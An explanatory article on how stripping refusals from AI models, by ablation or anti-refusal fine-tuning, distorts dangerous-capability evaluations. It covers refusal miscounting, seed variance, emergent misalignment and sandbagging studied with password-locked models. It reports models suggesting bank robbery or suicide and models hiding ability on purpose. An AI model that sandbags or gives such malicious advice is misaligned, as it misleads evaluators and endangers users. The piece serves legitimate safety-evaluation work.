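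Some individual losses were larger than the averages. One version of OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2 points on a set of short Python problems but only 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An evaluator who tested only general knowledge would have missed the coding loss, and might then have blamed a poor hacking score on the original model rather than the fine-tuning.

The worst case was an extra version of Gemma 4 31B, which Young made to test a correction for the model's architecture. Its score on one programming benchmark fell from about 93% to 40%, while its mathematics score hardly changed. The edit had passed the ablation tool's check for damage, which compares the original and altered models' predictions for the first token of replies to harmless prompts. Across 56 altered models, this measure did not correlate with lost ability, while a comparison of predictions over whole replies correlated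 moderately.

If fine-tuning reduces the model's ability, the score understates what the released model can do. It also understates the worst case, because an attacker might alter the model more carefully.

### Leftover refusals

Leftover refusals also lower the score, but an evaluator who knows the compliance rate can partly correct for them. In the worked example, dividing the 60% score by the compliance rate of 0.95 gives the variant's 63% accuracy on the questions it answered, provided the refusals were counted correctly.

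Young sent 972 harmful requests to one version of Gemma 4 31B. A search for stock phrases counted 22.3% of the replies as refusals, while WildGuard, a language model trained to judge refusals and harmful replies, counted 0.6%. If a variant like this scored 60% on a capability test, correcting for refusals would raise the score to 77% using the first count but leave it at about 60% using the second.

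Phrase searches can count a helpful answer as a refusal because it includes a warning. Across the 42 altered models in Young's study, about 91% of the replies that only the phrase search counted as refusals matched just safety and disclaimer terms such as "illegal" or "harmful". Searching only the first 100 tokens brought the two methods' counts together on average, but they still differed by 7 points for a typical model, and either count could be the higher one. No person checked the replies, so nobody knows which count was more accurate. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite problem, with models that declined without using any standard phrase.

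Some replies are neither refusals nor useful answers. For the 32 larger altered models in the study, WildGuard labeled 32.3% of replies as refusals, and a separate classifier labeled 51.0% as harmful. The remaining 16.8% were neither refusals nor harmful. An evaluator who marked such replies as wrong answers would attribute them all to a lack of ability.

Only some of that 16.8% is likely to be disguised refusal. A model can answer a mildly worded request harmlessly, and the classifiers make mistakes. The study also cut replies off at 512 tokens, which left about two thirds of the non-refused replies from the 42 models unfinished. A reply can look harmless because it was cut off before the dangerous part. The figure is a good reason to read a sample of wrong answers, but it shouldn't be used to correct scores on other tests.

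Refusals can also depend on the subject. After standard ablation methods, Gemma 4 31B refused requests for malicious code an average of 49 percentage points more often than the older Gemma 2 27B, but it refused requests from four public benchmarks slightly less often. An evaluator who checked Gemma 4's compliance only on public benchmarks could therefore mistake its refusals in a hacking test for a lack of skill.

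The method also affects how often the altered model still refuses. Deleting a single refusal direction failed on Gemma 4 31B, which refused 89.3% of the harmful requests before and 90.1% after. The version that refused only 0.6% was made with arbitrary-rank ablation, which adjusts many weight matrices so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. For Qwen3.8 27B, the study's best version still refused 14.0% of the requests, while a version that someone else had published refused 1.4% and had an average benchmark score within a point of the original model's. An evaluator who tested only the study's version would have underestimated the capabilities of a model that anyone could already download.

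Developers' own helpful-only variants can still refuse some requests too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3-mini without safety data, but the model still refused in some domains.

### Results that change from run to run

Repeating the same alteration can produce a noticeably different model. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on harmless instructions, repeating each training run with five random seeds. They then tested 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests. The 9-point gap in compliance mentioned earlier was the largest they found.

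Testing added more variation when the researchers let the models choose their words with some randomness, as chat products usually do. The same model could then refuse a request once and comply the next time. This randomness also raised average compliance slightly for the Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

The study measured safety, not capability, but an unstable compliance rate also makes a capability score unstable. If a model is right on 70% of the questions it answers, a 9-point change in compliance moves its score by about 6 points, which is enough to move it across a threshold.

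Ablation results also depend on the random seed. Young used an automated search to choose the layers and strength of each edit, then repeated the search with a second seed for five methods on two small Qwen models. The refusal rate changed in all ten combinations, typically by 9.4 percentage points and once by 25.2. With the first seed, arbitrary-rank ablation left the newer Qwen model with a refusal rate 14 points higher than the older one's, but this difference disappeared with the second seed.

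Averaging more runs reduces this error, but slowly. The study's results imply a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single run, so the average of three runs would still have a standard error of about 5. This estimate comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models may vary less or more.

Random differences between fine-tuning runs can raise or lower a score. A single unlucky run is especially misleading for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker can make several variants and keep the best one. The best result from a few attempts therefore matters more than the method's average result.

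Fine-tuning through a company's service adds variation that the evaluator can't see. Fraser and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions made open models more likely to comply with unsafe requests, but training on the same kinds of instructions made OpenAI's GPT-4o mini less likely to. They suspected that OpenAI had added safety measures during or after training. Partway through the tests, OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of questions on political beliefs, and they had to drop ten questions.

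### Changed conduct

Removing safety training can change what a model tends to do as well as what it will answer. OpenAI's researchers saw this while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it malicious in others. After they trained GPT-4o to give incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

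Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a helpful-only version, which OpenAI had made by leaving refusals out of the training examples and rewarding the model for answering every request. The researchers asked this version 44 questions on subjects such as health, politics and power. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

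The helpful-only model scored 7% on this measure before it was exposed to any bad advice. Its misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model was not malicious in general. This is still a serious change for an evaluator, because learning to answer every request meant that the model could encourage someone to self-harm.

The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in one subject at a time, such as health, law or personal finance. Both became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

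When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, however, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

Anti-refusal training does not normally reward wrong answers, so these experiments don't show that it makes models malicious, but they give evaluators a reason to check the quality of the training answers. A dataset written by a weak model may contain many mistakes, and a model trained on it could learn to give bad advice as well as to comply. Wang and colleagues also found that further training on 200 harmless examples could reverse misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but an evaluator who tried this would have to check that the refusals had not come back.

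Changes in the model's behavior matter much less in some tests than in others. A virology exam measures what the model can do. If the variant tries to answer, its attitude toward people probably has little effect on whether it can explain how a virus replicates. Other tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user or breaks out of a test environment unprompted. In those tests, a helpful-only variant is a poor substitute for the released model, because the training that OpenAI left out of its variant may be what prevents the behavior. The variant will probably look worse than the released model, but it is hard to predict by how much.

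Long tasks with tools can mix capability with willingness. Suppose a helpful-only variant completes a simulated attack because it is willing to use a password it found, while the released model stops and asks for permission. The result shows that the model has the skills to finish the attack, but not that the released model would do the same during ordinary work, so an evaluator should report it as a measure of capability only.

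### Weak elicitation and hidden ability

A variant can answer every question and still perform below its ability. The evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too little time or no suitable tools. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Both problems make the score too low, and counting refusals won't reveal either one.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied hidden ability by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers knew what each model could do with the password, so they could test whether fine-tuning recovered that ability without it.

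In experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless given a password, fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the ability fully. Training on one kind of task could even recover abilities in others, including some locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no good examples to train on. However, they warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality examples, which are likely to be hard to get if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing them.

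This helps evaluators who can write expert answers, but ordinary anti-refusal training may not expose sandbagging. If the training examples contain mediocre answers, the model can imitate them closely without producing its best answers. Reinforcement learning can also fail, because it can't reward a good answer that the model never gives.

The experiments may also overstate how easily hidden ability can be recovered, because the researchers hid it with fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may be particularly good at undoing that. A model that works out for itself when to underperform could be harder to expose, especially if it behaves differently in training than in testing.

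An evaluator can look for hidden ability by adding a few expert answers to the training data and testing the model on other topics. If ten answers about one laboratory method greatly improve the model's score on unrelated methods, the training is more likely to have revealed ability that the earlier test missed than to have taught the model that much new knowledge. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the answers may not have been good enough to bring it out.

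### When a higher score is the right one

Some training adds ability instead of revealing it. Suppose the undamaged model from the worked example can get 70% of a test right, and training on a thousand specialist examples raises this to 78%. The new score then overstates what the released model can do by 8 points.

For an open-weight model, 78% may still be the better estimate of worst-case capability, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could collect similar examples and train it the same way. OpenAI trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking for this reason. If someone misusing the model could get better data or more computing power than the evaluator, even 78% would be too low.

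If the company behind a closed model offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure, a misuser can't add the extra 8 points through training. The higher score then applies to a scenario where someone steals the weights or the company later releases them, and an evaluator should state that condition when reporting it.

If the specialist training examples include the test's own questions, the model may remember the answers, and the score will overstate what it can do for a misuser with a new problem. The WMDP benchmark had this problem in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Examples that only copy the test's format can also raise a score, because the model learns how to present an answer without learning more about the subject.

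### Checks on a variant

Evaluators can check for this distortion by training a control version of the model on harmless data, with the same method and number of examples. Suppose that, on difficult but harmless biology questions, the original gets 70% right, the control 69% and the variant 63%. The training process accounts for about 1 point of the loss, and the other 6 probably come from the anti-refusal examples. The evaluator could try to recover those points by writing better answers for those examples. If the control also scored 63%, the examples would not be the main problem, and the evaluator should change the training method.

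The control's training data needs care, because ordinary instruction datasets can weaken refusals and change a model's style. Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the questions in two public datasets, then trained it on those answers. The resulting model was far less likely to comply with unsafe requests than one trained on the datasets' original answers. Training a model on its own answers to harmless questions therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of the training process. For refusal ablation, a comparable control would delete a randomly chosen direction.

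Running general benchmarks before and after the alteration can reveal damage that the control doesn't explain. The benchmarks should require the same kind of work as the dangerous test. If that test involves writing code, the evaluator should include programming problems, since some of Young's models lost programming ability while keeping their general knowledge. Multiple-choice questions alone are not enough. Comparing the two models' predictions over whole replies is a quick additional check, but it can't replace the benchmarks.

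The evaluator should also count refusals on the dangerous-capability test itself, because the model may comply with other requests at a quite different rate. For the variant in the worked example, a full report would give the raw score of 60%, the compliance rate of 95% and the accuracy of 63% on answered questions.

People need to check automatic counts of refusals. Young recommends using at least two automatic judges and having people read a random sample of the replies the judges disagree on. If people read 100 of these replies and find that one judge was wrong on 10, its error rate on such replies is 10%, give or take about 6 percentage points. People should also read some replies the judges agree on, since the judges could be making the same mistake.

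Using several methods and seeds reduces the risk that one failed alteration distorts the score. Young suggests using at least one method that deletes refusal directions and one that makes broader changes to the weights, each with two or more seeds. For models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, a typical search on one GPU took 18 minutes for the simpler methods and 81 minutes for arbitrary-rank ablation. A second seed is therefore practical for most evaluators, although they also have to test every extra model. The comparison should also include fine-tuned variants, because ablation can't show what further training would achieve.

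Counting a question as solved if any of the variants gets it right can inflate the score on multiple-choice tests, though it can work for open-ended tasks that are hard to solve by luck. With four options per question, three variants that guess independently will together get at least one right answer on 58% of the questions. It is safer to choose the best variant on one half of the test and report its score on the other half, which also avoids rewarding a lucky run.

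If an ablated variant and a fine-tuned one both get a question wrong, damage from the alteration is a less likely explanation, because the two methods change the model in different ways. Weak elicitation could still explain both failures. The evaluator should give both variants better tools, more attempts and a few expert examples before concluding that the original model lacks the ability.
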